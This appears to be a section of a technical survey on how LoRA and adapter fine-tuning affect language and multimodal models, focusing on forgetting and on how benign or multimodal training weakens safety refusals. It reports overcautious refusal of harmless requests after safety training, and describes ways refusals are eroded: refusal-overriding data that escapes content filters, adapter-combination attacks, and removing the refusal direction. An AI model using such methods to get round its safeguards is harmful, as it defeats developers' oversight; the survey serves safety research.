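Safety training provides the clearest case of a small update changing one behaviour while leaving others largely intact. Models trained to reason at length often become worse at refusing harmful requests, and training them to refuse again tends to damage their reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid this damage by applying rank-one LoRA to the MLPs. They trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. LoRA made the models about as safe as full retraining did, and their scores on mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the originals, whereas full retraining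 lowered them.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that full retraining harms reasoning because it changes the weights in many unnecessary directions. They measured its weight changes by *stable rank*, a rough count of how many directions a matrix uses with comparable strength:

$$\frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\max_k \sigma_k^2}$$

In most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the weight changes from full retraining had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, so they used far more directions than refusal seems to require.

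Rank-one updates hardly affected the models' mathematics, which is reassuring about their reasoning, but they completely changed how the models responded to harmful requests. If an update this small can add refusals, a similarly small one could presumably remove them. Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses.

### Why spare rank can do harm

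Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a linear model. A weight matrix $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ performs an old task perfectly and is then trained on a new task whose inputs lie along different directions. The new inputs contain a little noise along the old task's directions. The old weights turn this noise into errors, so full retraining erases those weights if it runs until the loss stops falling.

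LoRA can't change every direction, so it uses its limited rank where the loss falls most, which is on the new task. Any rank left over goes to erasing the old task. Suppose the new task needs rank $r_{\text{new}}$ and the adapter has a rank $r$ at least that high. If $C$ is the error of a model that always outputs zero, and $d$ is the stable rank of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, the error on the old task is at most about

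$$C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d}$$

If refusing needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 16, there are 15 spare directions. Changes in those directions could remove at most about 1% of an old skill spread over 1,500 directions, but could remove half of one spread over 30. A related bound shows that LoRA can't learn the new task well if it is spread over many more directions than the adapter's rank.

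Xue and Mirzasoleiman also gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and measured how well it still followed instructions. LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off between safety and instruction-following. They argue that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning, which would fit the theory, but they didn't measure this, and the model was much smaller than the others. Real fine-tuning usually stops long before the old weights would disappear in the linear model, so the formula is more useful for explaining why spare rank might hurt than for choosing a rank.

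Nobody knows $r_{\text{new}}$ for images or sound. The speech systems covered so far use ranks from 2 to 320, so at least some of them may use a much higher rank than they need.

### The same score from different weights

Two models can do equally well on a task even though training changed their weights in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) calls the apparent match between LoRA and full retraining an "illusion of equivalence". It compares the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. Full retraining made small adjustments to the strongest existing vectors, while LoRA added strong new ones that pointed in very different directions from the originals.

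They call these new vectors *intruder dimensions*. If $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix, a singular vector $y_j$ of the trained matrix is an intruder when

$$\max_i\, \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

for some chosen threshold $\epsilon$.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, reducing these vectors to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the trained task by only 0.1%. Weakening original singular vectors of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that the intruders caused much of the forgetting and that keeping them at full strength did little for accuracy on the trained task.

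Forgetting also depended on the training settings. On RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies text, LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full retraining, but it caused more when the learning rate was high. Changing $\alpha$ had a large effect on forgetting even when accuracy on the trained task stayed almost the same. So two adapters with the same rank, the same number of parameters and nearly the same test score can have quite different side effects.

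Merging several adapters in a row made forgetting worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each one. The model lost its earlier skills faster than with full retraining, and the loss was worst at the lowest ranks. A developer who merges an image adapter and then trains and merges a speech adapter might run into the same problem, though the experiment involved only text.

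Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, doubt that intruders are the main issue. In their experiments, every method that learned the new data well put most of its update into unfamiliar directions, including ordinary retraining of the same matrices. They look instead at how evenly an update uses its directions, which they measure by *effective rank*:

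$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A rank-two update with equal singular values has an effective rank of 2. If the values are 9 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.4. Sawada and Goyal found that LoRA used a smaller share of its available rank as the rank grew. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters of rank 896 had an effective rank of 361.

They then added a term to the loss that rewards spreading the update more evenly. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 19.6 to 14.65 on wiki text outside the training data and from 4.77 to 4.53 on the training data. The share of the update in unfamiliar directions hardly changed.

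So these adapters forgot less while using more directions, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from size. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Biderman and colleagues' finding that adapters with lower ranks forget less, because they varied the rank, while Sawada and Goyal kept it fixed and varied how evenly the update used the available directions. Sawada and Goyal's result may also be compatible with the experiment on intruders, since weakening the strongest new direction in a matrix makes the update more even.

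### An adapter that overrode instructions

Speech systems had already shown how much a small adapter can change. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) connected two audio encoders to the decoder Vicuna-13B through a Q-Former and added rank-8 LoRA to Vicuna's query and value projections. The trained parts had about 33 million parameters, or 0.24% of the whole system. Vicuna-13B has 40 layers with vectors 5,120 wide, so LoRA accounts for only about 6.6 million of these parameters.

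The system did well on the tasks it was trained on, such as transcribing speech and describing sounds. When given other tasks, it sometimes ignored the instruction and performed one it had been trained on. For example, it might transcribe a recording when asked to write a story based on it. Tang and colleagues call this *task over-fitting*.

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. For an answer $Y$, a recording $X$ and an instruction $I$,

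$$p(Y \mid X, I) \;\propto\; p(Y \mid X)\; p(I \mid Y, X)$$

Many of the training answers were short and almost fully determined by the recording, so $p(Y \mid X)$ became much higher for transcripts and captions than for other kinds of answer. If a transcript is 1,000 times as likely as a story given the recording alone, the instruction has to shift the odds towards the story by a factor of more than 1,000 before the system will write it.

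Tang and colleagues restored the missing abilities without further training by reducing the LoRA scaling factor. With a weaker adapter, the system answered questions and told stories about recordings, but it did considerably worse on the tasks it was trained on. So the decoder had kept these abilities, and the adapter was suppressing them. The soft tokens were the same at both settings, so they alone can't explain the difference. A projector can also suppress behaviour, though, as it did in the Qwen3 models that skipped their reasoning.

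A little more training largely resolved the conflict. Tang and colleagues had the system write 12 stories with the adapter turned down, then trained it on those stories for 12 steps. This restored the untrained abilities while keeping results on the trained tasks competitive. Both the problem and the fix came from small updates, which again suggests that neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training is a good guide to how much behaviour will change.

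### What speech training does to text ability

SALMONN's problem showed up on audio prompts, while Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026), in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, measured how speech training affects a model's handling of ordinary text. They trained two small decoders, SmolLM2-360M and SmolLM2-1.7B, to transcribe 48,000 hours of English speech. Their system represents speech as new vocabulary tokens with trained vectors, rather than as soft tokens from a projector.

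They compared full retraining and LoRA with *depth up-scaling*, which inserts new layers at even intervals between the decoder's frozen layers and trains only the new ones. Each new layer starts with its output matrices at zero, so at first it passes its input through unchanged. The table shows the share of words wrong on the easier LibriSpeech test and the average accuracy on eight text tests, both in percent.

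| Decoder and method | Trained parameters | Words wrong | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360M, original | none | – | 56.8 |
| 360M, full retraining | 360 million | 2.7 | 34.6 |
| 360M, LoRA | 200 million | 11.3 | 34.9 |
| 360M, inserted layers | 200 million | 3.1 | 54.9 |
| 1.7B, original | none | – | 69.0 |
| 1.7B, full retraining | 1.87 billion | 2.3 | 36.5 |
| 1.7B, LoRA | 660 million | 3.2 | 33.4 |
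| 1.7B, inserted layers | 660 million | 2.4 | 60.8 |

The drops are worse than they look, because all eight tests are multiple-choice or yes/no and random guessing would average about 34%. Full retraining and LoRA both left the model scoring close to that, so both wiped out nearly all the ability these tests measure. The small differences between them don't show which method does less harm to the model's text ability.

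The comparison between LoRA and inserted layers is more useful because both trained the same number of parameters on the same data. In the smaller decoder, text accuracy fell by 22.0 points with LoRA and by 1.9 with inserted layers. Where the new parameters were placed and how they acted mattered far more than how many there were. Placing all the new layers in the upper half of the decoder preserved text ability best, with losses of 0.9 and 2.7 points in the two models, but led to more transcription errors.

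A typical speech adapter may damage a decoder's text ability less than these results suggest. To match the number of parameters in the inserted layers, Yano and colleagues gave LoRA ranks of 144 and 356, much higher than usual. They also trained without the text-only data that many developers mix in to protect text ability. LoRA's high error rate on speech in the smaller decoder suggests that its training went poorly. The paper lists only one peak learning rate, and a lower one might have preserved more text ability, since the learning rate strongly affected forgetting in the RoBERTa experiments. In the work on 3D point clouds, too, the damage to text ability varied greatly between decoders.

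Yano and colleagues note that removing the inserted layers restores the original text model exactly. Turning off a separate LoRA adapter does the same, so the losses in the table apply to adapters that are merged or left on when the model processes text.

The added weights have to stay on for spoken input. In one example, Yano and colleagues played the 1.7B models a sentence and gave them new instructions, asking for a French translation, a simpler version and a summary. The model with inserted layers, in a version designed for speech, did all three, although it had been trained only on transcription. The fully retrained model answered each request by repeating the word "in".

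## Does learning a new kind of input weaken refusals?

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's refusals before and after it learned to read images. They sent the same 500 harmful instructions, as plain text, to Vicuna-7B and to LLaVA-1.5, a vision model built on Vicuna-7B. The instructions came from AdvBench, a standard test set. They counted a request as answered if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases.

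Vicuna answered 3.28% of the requests. LLaVA answered 6.45% after training that updated all the decoder's weights, and 10.62% after training with LoRA. Vision training therefore weakened refusals, and it weakened them more with LoRA, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters.

Harmful training data was part of the cause. A safety classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples as harmful, fewer than one in a thousand. Zong and colleagues removed these and trained both versions again. The rates fell to 5.77% with full training and 5.96% with LoRA, a difference of about one request. The researchers suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, and so picked up more from the harmful ones. The similar rates after cleaning fit this explanation, though the original gap was only about 20 requests.

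Cleaning the data did not bring the rates all the way back to Vicuna's. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, the remaining gap on plain requests was small, with Vicuna answering 0.38% and the cleaned LoRA version 0.96%. When the researchers added a line that pushed the model to agree, Vicuna-13B answered 50% and both cleaned versions of LLaVA answered 63%.

### Filtered data still weakened refusals

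In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered the data more thoroughly, dropping every example whose text or image a classifier flagged as unsafe. They then used LLaVA's recipe to teach Llama-2-Chat-7B to read images, updating all the decoder's weights.

On text-only requests, the harmful-answer rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, where many of the harmful requests are disguised. The average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language stayed at 51.4%, so the model hadn't got worse at everything.

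These increases are much larger than those on AdvBench, probably because the tests are harder. When Lee and colleagues used Vicuna-7B instead of Llama, the average harmful-answer rate over both tests rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. LLaVA, which uses the same decoder and recipe, answered only about 6% of the requests in AdvBench. A test of blunt requests, such as AdvBench, can therefore miss most of the damage to refusals.

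Lee and colleagues also looked for the layers responsible. Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognising and refusing malicious requests. For harmful questions, the vectors in those layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the original model's. In deeper layers the similarity was even lower, about 0.2, so the size of the change doesn't identify layers 6 to 14 as the cause. Freezing different groups of layers during training is more informative. The table gives the results as percentages, and the last column is average accuracy on three tests of image understanding.

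| Frozen layers | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, with images | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only change that helped. It did not reduce image understanding, but it prevented only about a third of the damage on text. The frozen layers still receive altered vectors from the layers before them, and the altered layers after them can still override a refusal. The baseline is a little uncertain, because the paper reports 58.6% in this experiment and 54.4% for what appears to be the same model in its main results.

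These runs show that full training on filtered data can weaken refusals. None of them used LoRA, so they don't show whether the same layers matter for an adapter.

### Teaching a model to refuse harmful images

The rates with images are a different kind of problem, because a text model never had the ability to refuse harmful images and so can't lose it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) notes that multimodal models typically inherit their refusals from the text decoder and get little safety training on other inputs, partly because unsafe multimodal data is much harder to collect.

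Zong and colleagues built such a dataset, VLGuard. Its training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 question–answer pairs. Harmful images come with an explanation of why they are harmful, and each safe image comes with one acceptable request and one that the model should refuse. Adding the dataset to LLaVA's original training data, where it made up 0.3% of the total, had a large effect on the 7B model:

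| Test, percentage answered | LLaVA | With VLGuard | With VLGuard, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, text only | 6.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Harmful instructions shown as pictures of text | 90.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Safe image, harmful request | 87.46 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Harmful image | 72.62 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

LoRA did as well as full training here. Only the last two rows come from VLGuard's own test set, which resembles the training data. When Zong and colleagues left all the privacy examples out of training, the model still refused every harmful image in the privacy category.

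Text-only safety data did not have this effect. It reduced the AdvBench rate to zero, but the model still answered 87% of the harmful instructions shown as pictures, so refusals learned from text don't automatically apply to the same words in an image.

As a side effect, the model usually refuses too much. Zong and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After further training on VLGuard alone, LLaVA answered 42% of these, down from 91%. Mixing in 5,000 ordinary examples raised the share to 81%. The problem can be worse in newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Rong and colleagues in which VLGuard training made Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refuse 95% of harmless requests on another test, up from 21%.

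Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off. When they mixed VLGuard into the vision training, Llama answered only 3.1% of harmful requests with images but 44.8% of text-only ones. When they trained on VLGuard afterwards, both rates fell to 0.7%, but the model refused 73% of XSTest's harmless questions and its image understanding score dropped from 64.3% to 42.3%.

Their solution was to average the weights of two models, one with this extra safety training and one with extra training on conversations about images:

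$$\theta = 0.4\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

Averaging blends two complete sets of weights, unlike merging a LoRA adapter. The averaged model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of text requests and 0.7% of requests with images, and scored 61.6% on image understanding. Averaging worked less well with Vicuna, where the averaged model scored 49.4% on image understanding, compared with 61.9% for the conversation model. Lee and colleagues chose the mixing ratio by its results on the same kinds of tests, so anyone averaging a new pair of models would need to search for a suitable ratio again.

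### Further training on speech

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, April 2026) comes closer to the systems in this report, because it keeps the encoder frozen and trains the decoder with LoRA. The study used Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. It applied LoRA of rank 8 or 16 to both attention and MLPs, and merged it into the weights after training.

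All three models could already understand speech, so the study tests further training on a familiar kind of input. It doesn't show what happens to refusals when a decoder is first trained on speech.

The main training set was 6,083 spoken factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. Roh and colleagues trained models on a quarter, half or three quarters of it, choosing the examples either at random or by criteria they expected to predict risk. The selected questions look as harmless as the rest. The researchers then played the models the 520 AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the range, across runs, of the percentage of answers judged harmful.

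| Model | Before training | Random data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 2.9–32.7 | 1.5–87.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9–24.6 | 2.9–32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2–12.3 | 2.5–37.7 |

Eight of the nine runs on random data raised the rate, which is good evidence that ordinary spoken questions can weaken refusals. General ability changed much less. Three of the worst-affected models had their scores on a set of reasoning problems change by −5.3, −4.0 and +0.7 points.

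The 87% figure deserves more caution because it comes from one run and the effect was fragile. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the same recordings before training, the rate was 1.0%, and with traffic noise it was 18.5%. The random results for Kimi-Audio also fluctuate, from 5.4% to 2.9% to 32.7% as the amount of data increases. Some of that is probably variation between runs.

The effect also depended on the kind of data. Training on examples with written-out reasoning left the rates on AdvBench almost unchanged, at 7.7–8.3% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.8–1.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The models sometimes began to comply, then identified the problem while reasoning and stopped complying.

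#### Audio and text had opposite effects

To find out whether sound itself was responsible, Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on transcripts of the same questions. With a quarter of the data, the harmful-answer rates were:

| Model | Before | Trained on audio | Trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

Training on audio weakened refusals more than training on text in Audio Flamingo 3, while the reverse was true in Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues attribute this to how sound reaches the decoder. Audio Flamingo 3 passes the encoder's vectors through a two-layer projector, which they think places speech far from the text on which the model learned to refuse. Training on speech would then weaken refusals where they are already weakest, while training on text would not affect them. They describe Qwen2.5-Omni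 as feeding the encoder's output to the decoder almost directly, so that speech and text overlap more.

This is a reasonable guess, but two models are too few to establish it. Both decoders derive from Qwen2.5-7B, which helps the comparison. However, Qwen2.5-Omni was trained at five times the learning rate, and the models' earlier safety training may also have differed.

#### Two remedies

The first remedy is to choose training data that is as unlike harmful requests as possible, but its effect depends on the model. Audio Flamingo 3 ended up safer than it started, with rates of 1.4–6.0%. Kimi-Audio's rates ranged from 0.2% to 21.5%. Qwen2.5-Omni got worse in every run, with rates of 1.7–10.8%.

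The second is a system prompt that tells the model to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests. Roh and colleagues added it to one badly affected version of each model. The rates on AdvBench fell from 65.6%, 24.4% and 30.1% to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.6%. On another set of harmful requests, they fell to between 0.4% and 5.9%. The prompt is easy to add, but anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out. Both tests contain only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the prompt also makes the models refuse harmless ones.

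### Do the models still recognise harm?

If a single instruction can bring refusals back, the models may still be able to tell which requests are harmful. Roh and colleagues argue that they are: training suppresses the refusal and leaves the recognition intact. They base this partly on the *refusal direction*, which comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). To find it, researchers run a model on harmful and harmless requests, take the vector $h$ at one position in one layer, and subtract the averages:

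$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{h_x \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The number $p(x)$ measures how far the vector for request $x$ points along this direction. In the original experiments, removing the direction from a model's activations made it answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, so the direction causally affects behaviour. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them has a similar overall effect.

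In Audio Flamingo 3, the average projection in a late layer fell from about 186 to 34 after the audio training run that reached a harmful-answer rate of 20%, and to 8 after the run that reached 32%. Training on transcripts left it near its original level. The projection therefore changed in line with the model's behaviour.

The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni is much weaker. Roh and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from harmful requests alone, by comparing the ones a model refused with the ones it answered. Audio Flamingo 3 had answered 40 of the 520, but Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one. Its "refusal direction" is therefore the average of 519 vectors minus the vector for a single request, and includes whatever was unusual about that request's topic, length or wording. The projection onto this direction fell from about 310 to 37 after training on audio and to 42 after training on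 text. The drop was slightly smaller for text, although Roh and colleagues say that text suppressed refusal more deeply, and the text-trained model gave more harmful answers.

The claim about recognition also needs its own evidence. A frozen encoder produces the same vectors as before, but the altered decoder may no longer represent a request as harmful.

#### A direct test on text models

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well text models recognize harmful requests. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, producing 138 versions. For most versions, they applied rank-16 LoRA to the attention projections alone and trained on only 1,600 examples. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10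 percentage points.

For each original model, they trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal vectors. They then applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the fine-tuned models still represent the distinction in the same way, whereas new classifiers trained on each version would show only that the information was present, possibly in a new form.

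They read the vectors at two positions. The first is the last token of the request, where the model has seen everything the user asked. The second is the last formatting token before the answer, where the model computes its first word. To measure how well the two groups stay apart, they divided the distance between the average scores by the spread of the scores, and compared the result with the original model's:

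| Position | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 103% | 101% |
| Last token before the answer | 38% | 87% |

The classifiers worked as well as ever on vectors taken at the request in all 138 versions, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. But just before the answer, the vectors for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. The further they had moved, the more often the model answered harmful requests, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between the remaining separation and the rise in harmful answers. Within a single model, the vectors had moved furthest for the requests it went on to answer.

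These results support Roh and colleagues' main idea but contradict their claim that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both recognition and refusal. Recognition also survived in Cao and colleagues' versions of text models, so a frozen audio encoder isn't what preserves it.

The near-perfect numbers somewhat overstate how well the classifiers detect harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may differ in style. On requests from other sources, the versions with weakened refusals kept 84% of the original separation at the request and 46% before the answer. The loss is still clearly larger before the answer, but recognition also weakened somewhat. Cao and colleagues also point out that a classifier shows which information is present, not whether the model uses it.

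This suggests that a harm detector fitted to the original model's vectors may keep working after an adapter has weakened the model's refusals. None of these studies tested this on a decoder that had just learned to read images or sound.

### Which harmless data weakens refusals?

In Cao and colleagues' study, the effect on refusals varied widely among the five training datasets. Three contained general instructions and answers. Training on one of these, Alpaca, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, and training on the other two did so in 18 and 15. For these three datasets, the median increases in the rate of harmful answers were between 15 and 22 points. The remaining two, school mathematics and medical exam questions, mostly changed the rate by only a few points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave instructions for a bank robbery after training on Alpaca, but still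 refused after training on the same amount of mathematics.

If this pattern carries over to other inputs, a narrow task such as transcription or turning webpages into code may do less harm than open-ended conversations about pictures, which are a large part of LLaVA's training data. But the pattern has exceptions. Training on mathematics weakened refusals by 23 to 35 points in one of the eight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from LoRA on the same mathematics dataset in Llama-3.1-8B, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless training with plain LoRA raised the refusal rate from 82% to 95% in one test. Cao and colleagues also repeated each LoRA run three times with different random seeds, and the results for the same model and data differed by up to 26 points. A study that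 uses single runs, like the audio study, can't rule out differences of that size.

LoRA weakened refusals less than full training did, which is also the opposite of Zong and colleagues' first result. Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests before training. After training on the same three instruction datasets, it answered 34–59% with LoRA and 54–84% with full training. Although LoRA adapted only the attention projections, it still removed a large part of the model's refusals.

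#### Overriding a refusal

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why some harmless data is risky. They found that ordinary instruction data barely changed refusals, but refusals weakened when the data paired normal, helpful answers with harmless requests that the model had initially tended to refuse. Such examples train the model to replace a refusal with an answer, and under some conditions this change spread to harmful requests that were not in the training data.

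They scored answers to AdvBench from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help with the harmful request. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary data, 2.82 after training on the data that overrode its refusals, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. A content filter flagged none of the examples that overrode refusals. Screening a dataset for harmful content can therefore miss data that weakens refusals, so a developer could also check how often the original model refuses the training requests.

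The first of those scores is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' results. An average of 1.13 means that at most 13% of the answers scored above 1, yet Cao and colleagues found that the same model answered at least 34% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca. Wang and colleagues used a cleaned version of that dataset, and the two groups chose their requests and judged the answers differently. These differences might explain the gap, but neither group tested this.

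The explanation suggests that teaching a decoder to read a new kind of input could weaken its refusals of harmful requests. A text model asked about a picture may at first reply that it can't see images. Training on image questions replaces that reply with an answer, which is also a change from refusing to complying. No experiment has tested whether this change weakens refusals of harmful requests. The work on refusal directions gives some reason to doubt that it does, since refusals based on a lack of ability form a separate group from safety refusals.

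#### When the damage appears

Refusals can weaken unevenly during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved towards those of a model trained on harmful data. The weights moved quickly at first, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score dropped below 1 later, when the weights were moving more slowly. A safety test early in training would therefore have missed most of the decline.

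In Cao and colleagues' runs, by contrast, harmful answers had already risen by 9 points after an eighth of the training, and by 22 points at the end. An early test would have detected the increase but underestimated its final size.

### Has the model lost the distinction, or lowered its guard?

A model that has stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless requests needs different treatment from one that still distinguishes them but refuses less of everything. Refusal rates can separate the two cases if the test includes both kinds of request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, do this with signal detection theory. If a model refuses a share $H$ of harmful requests and a share $F$ of harmless ones, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

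$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $d'$ measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, and $c$ is the threshold for refusing. A higher $c$ means fewer refusals overall. Applying these formulas to Zong and colleagues' results on XSTest gives:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 90.5% | 26.0% | 1.95 | −0.33 |
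| LLaVA, full training | 73.5% | 8.8% | 1.98 | 0.36 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 69.0% | 12.0% | 1.67 | 0.34 |

Full training hardly changed the separation. Its whole effect was to shift the threshold, which made LLaVA more willing to answer everything. The LoRA version may also have lost some of the separation, but with only 450 questions, that difference could be due to chance. The values are approximate because the formulas assume that both kinds of request have bell-shaped scores with equal spread. They agree with the finding that models can still recognize harmful requests after they stop refusing them.

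#### A blank image can move the threshold

Text-only tests don't show how a model behaves when an image is present. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 open models, five of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. They attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. The picture clearly moved the threshold for refusing in 17 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and more permissive in 7.

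Two of the models were versions of LLaVA that Zong and colleagues had released, one trained on the cleaned data and the other with VLGuard added. The table gives the percentage of requests the models refused.

| Version of LLaVA | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank image | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data | 61.8 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 4.8 |
| With VLGuard | 87.2 | 95.4 | 56.8 | 71.9 |

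Adding an empty picture to harmful requests halved refusals in the version trained on ordinary image data and raised them in the version trained with safety data. The safety data pairs many images with refusals, which apparently taught the model to be more cautious when a request includes an image, while ordinary image data taught it to be less cautious.

A picture can change refusals without changing how the model reads the request. In most of the models, the picture came after the request, so the causal mask kept the request's words from attending to it, yet refusals still changed. When Zhang and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to the picture, the change in refusals disappeared fully or partly in four of the five models they tested. This puts the effect close to where Cao and colleagues found theirs, at the start of the model's answer.

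Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text rather than the image. The ten recent models they tested refused 79–99.6% of harmful requests in plain text, and most changed little when an image was added. Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, but the two results conflict less than that suggests, because the wording of the request can matter most even if an image shifts the threshold for refusal by a large amount. In Li and colleagues' own data, for example, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful requests in plain text and 95.6% with a blank image.

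Their high refusal rates also suggest that current vision models are safer than LLaVA was, at least for direct requests in text. Harmful images are still a weak point. When a harmful image came with neutral text, the models' refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%.

An adapted model needs testing both with and without the new input. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model trained with rank-8 LoRA on harmful image data had a misalignment score of 1 on text questions, close to the original model's score, and 39 on questions with images.

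For speech, the recent evidence is more reassuring. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) finds that refusals of harmful requests carry over from text to audio with little loss, and that every open model it tested refused more than 91% of such requests when nobody tried to trick the model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports small differences between audio and text. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave somewhat more toxic answers to audio, while Qwen2 gave somewhat more toxic answers to text. Phi-4 uses its speech adapter only when it processes sound, so its result is what we would expect if the adapter slightly weakened refusals. The sound itself could also be the cause, and switching off the adapter wouldn't show which was responsible, because Phi-4 needs the adapter to understand speech.

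## Can the side effects be prevented?

As long as an adapter stays separate from the decoder's weights, a developer can prevent all its side effects by switching it off. Each adapted layer then computes $Wx$, as it did in the original model, whatever the adapter's rank, training data or length of training. The outputs match the original model's exactly if both runs use the same hardware, number format and batching, since differences in these can slightly change any model's outputs.

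Merging the update into the model's weights ends this guarantee. If the weights are in a 16-bit format, subtracting the update afterwards recovers the originals only approximately, because rounding has discarded some digits. A developer who might want the original model back should keep a copy of it.

Combining adapters from different sources brings another risk. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a test on Qwen3-4B in which researchers trained an adapter on the MLPs to obey jailbreak prompts, then combined it with a harmless adapter on the attention layers. The refusal rate on those prompts fell from about 98% to about 10%, while accuracy on a set of yes/no questions fell by only one point. This was a deliberate attack, but it shows that a normal score on the intended task is little evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

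An adapter has to be on some of the time to be useful. Developers have tried switching it on for whole requests, for single tokens and for one modality at a time.

### Switching by request

Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal keeps its text model, Phi-4-Mini, frozen throughout and turns on each adapter only for requests with the matching type of input. For speech, Microsoft first trained the encoder and projector for 50,000 steps, but the system could then only transcribe. Microsoft next trained the projector and the LoRA for another 50,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, so the adapter learned both to read audio and to follow instructions about it.

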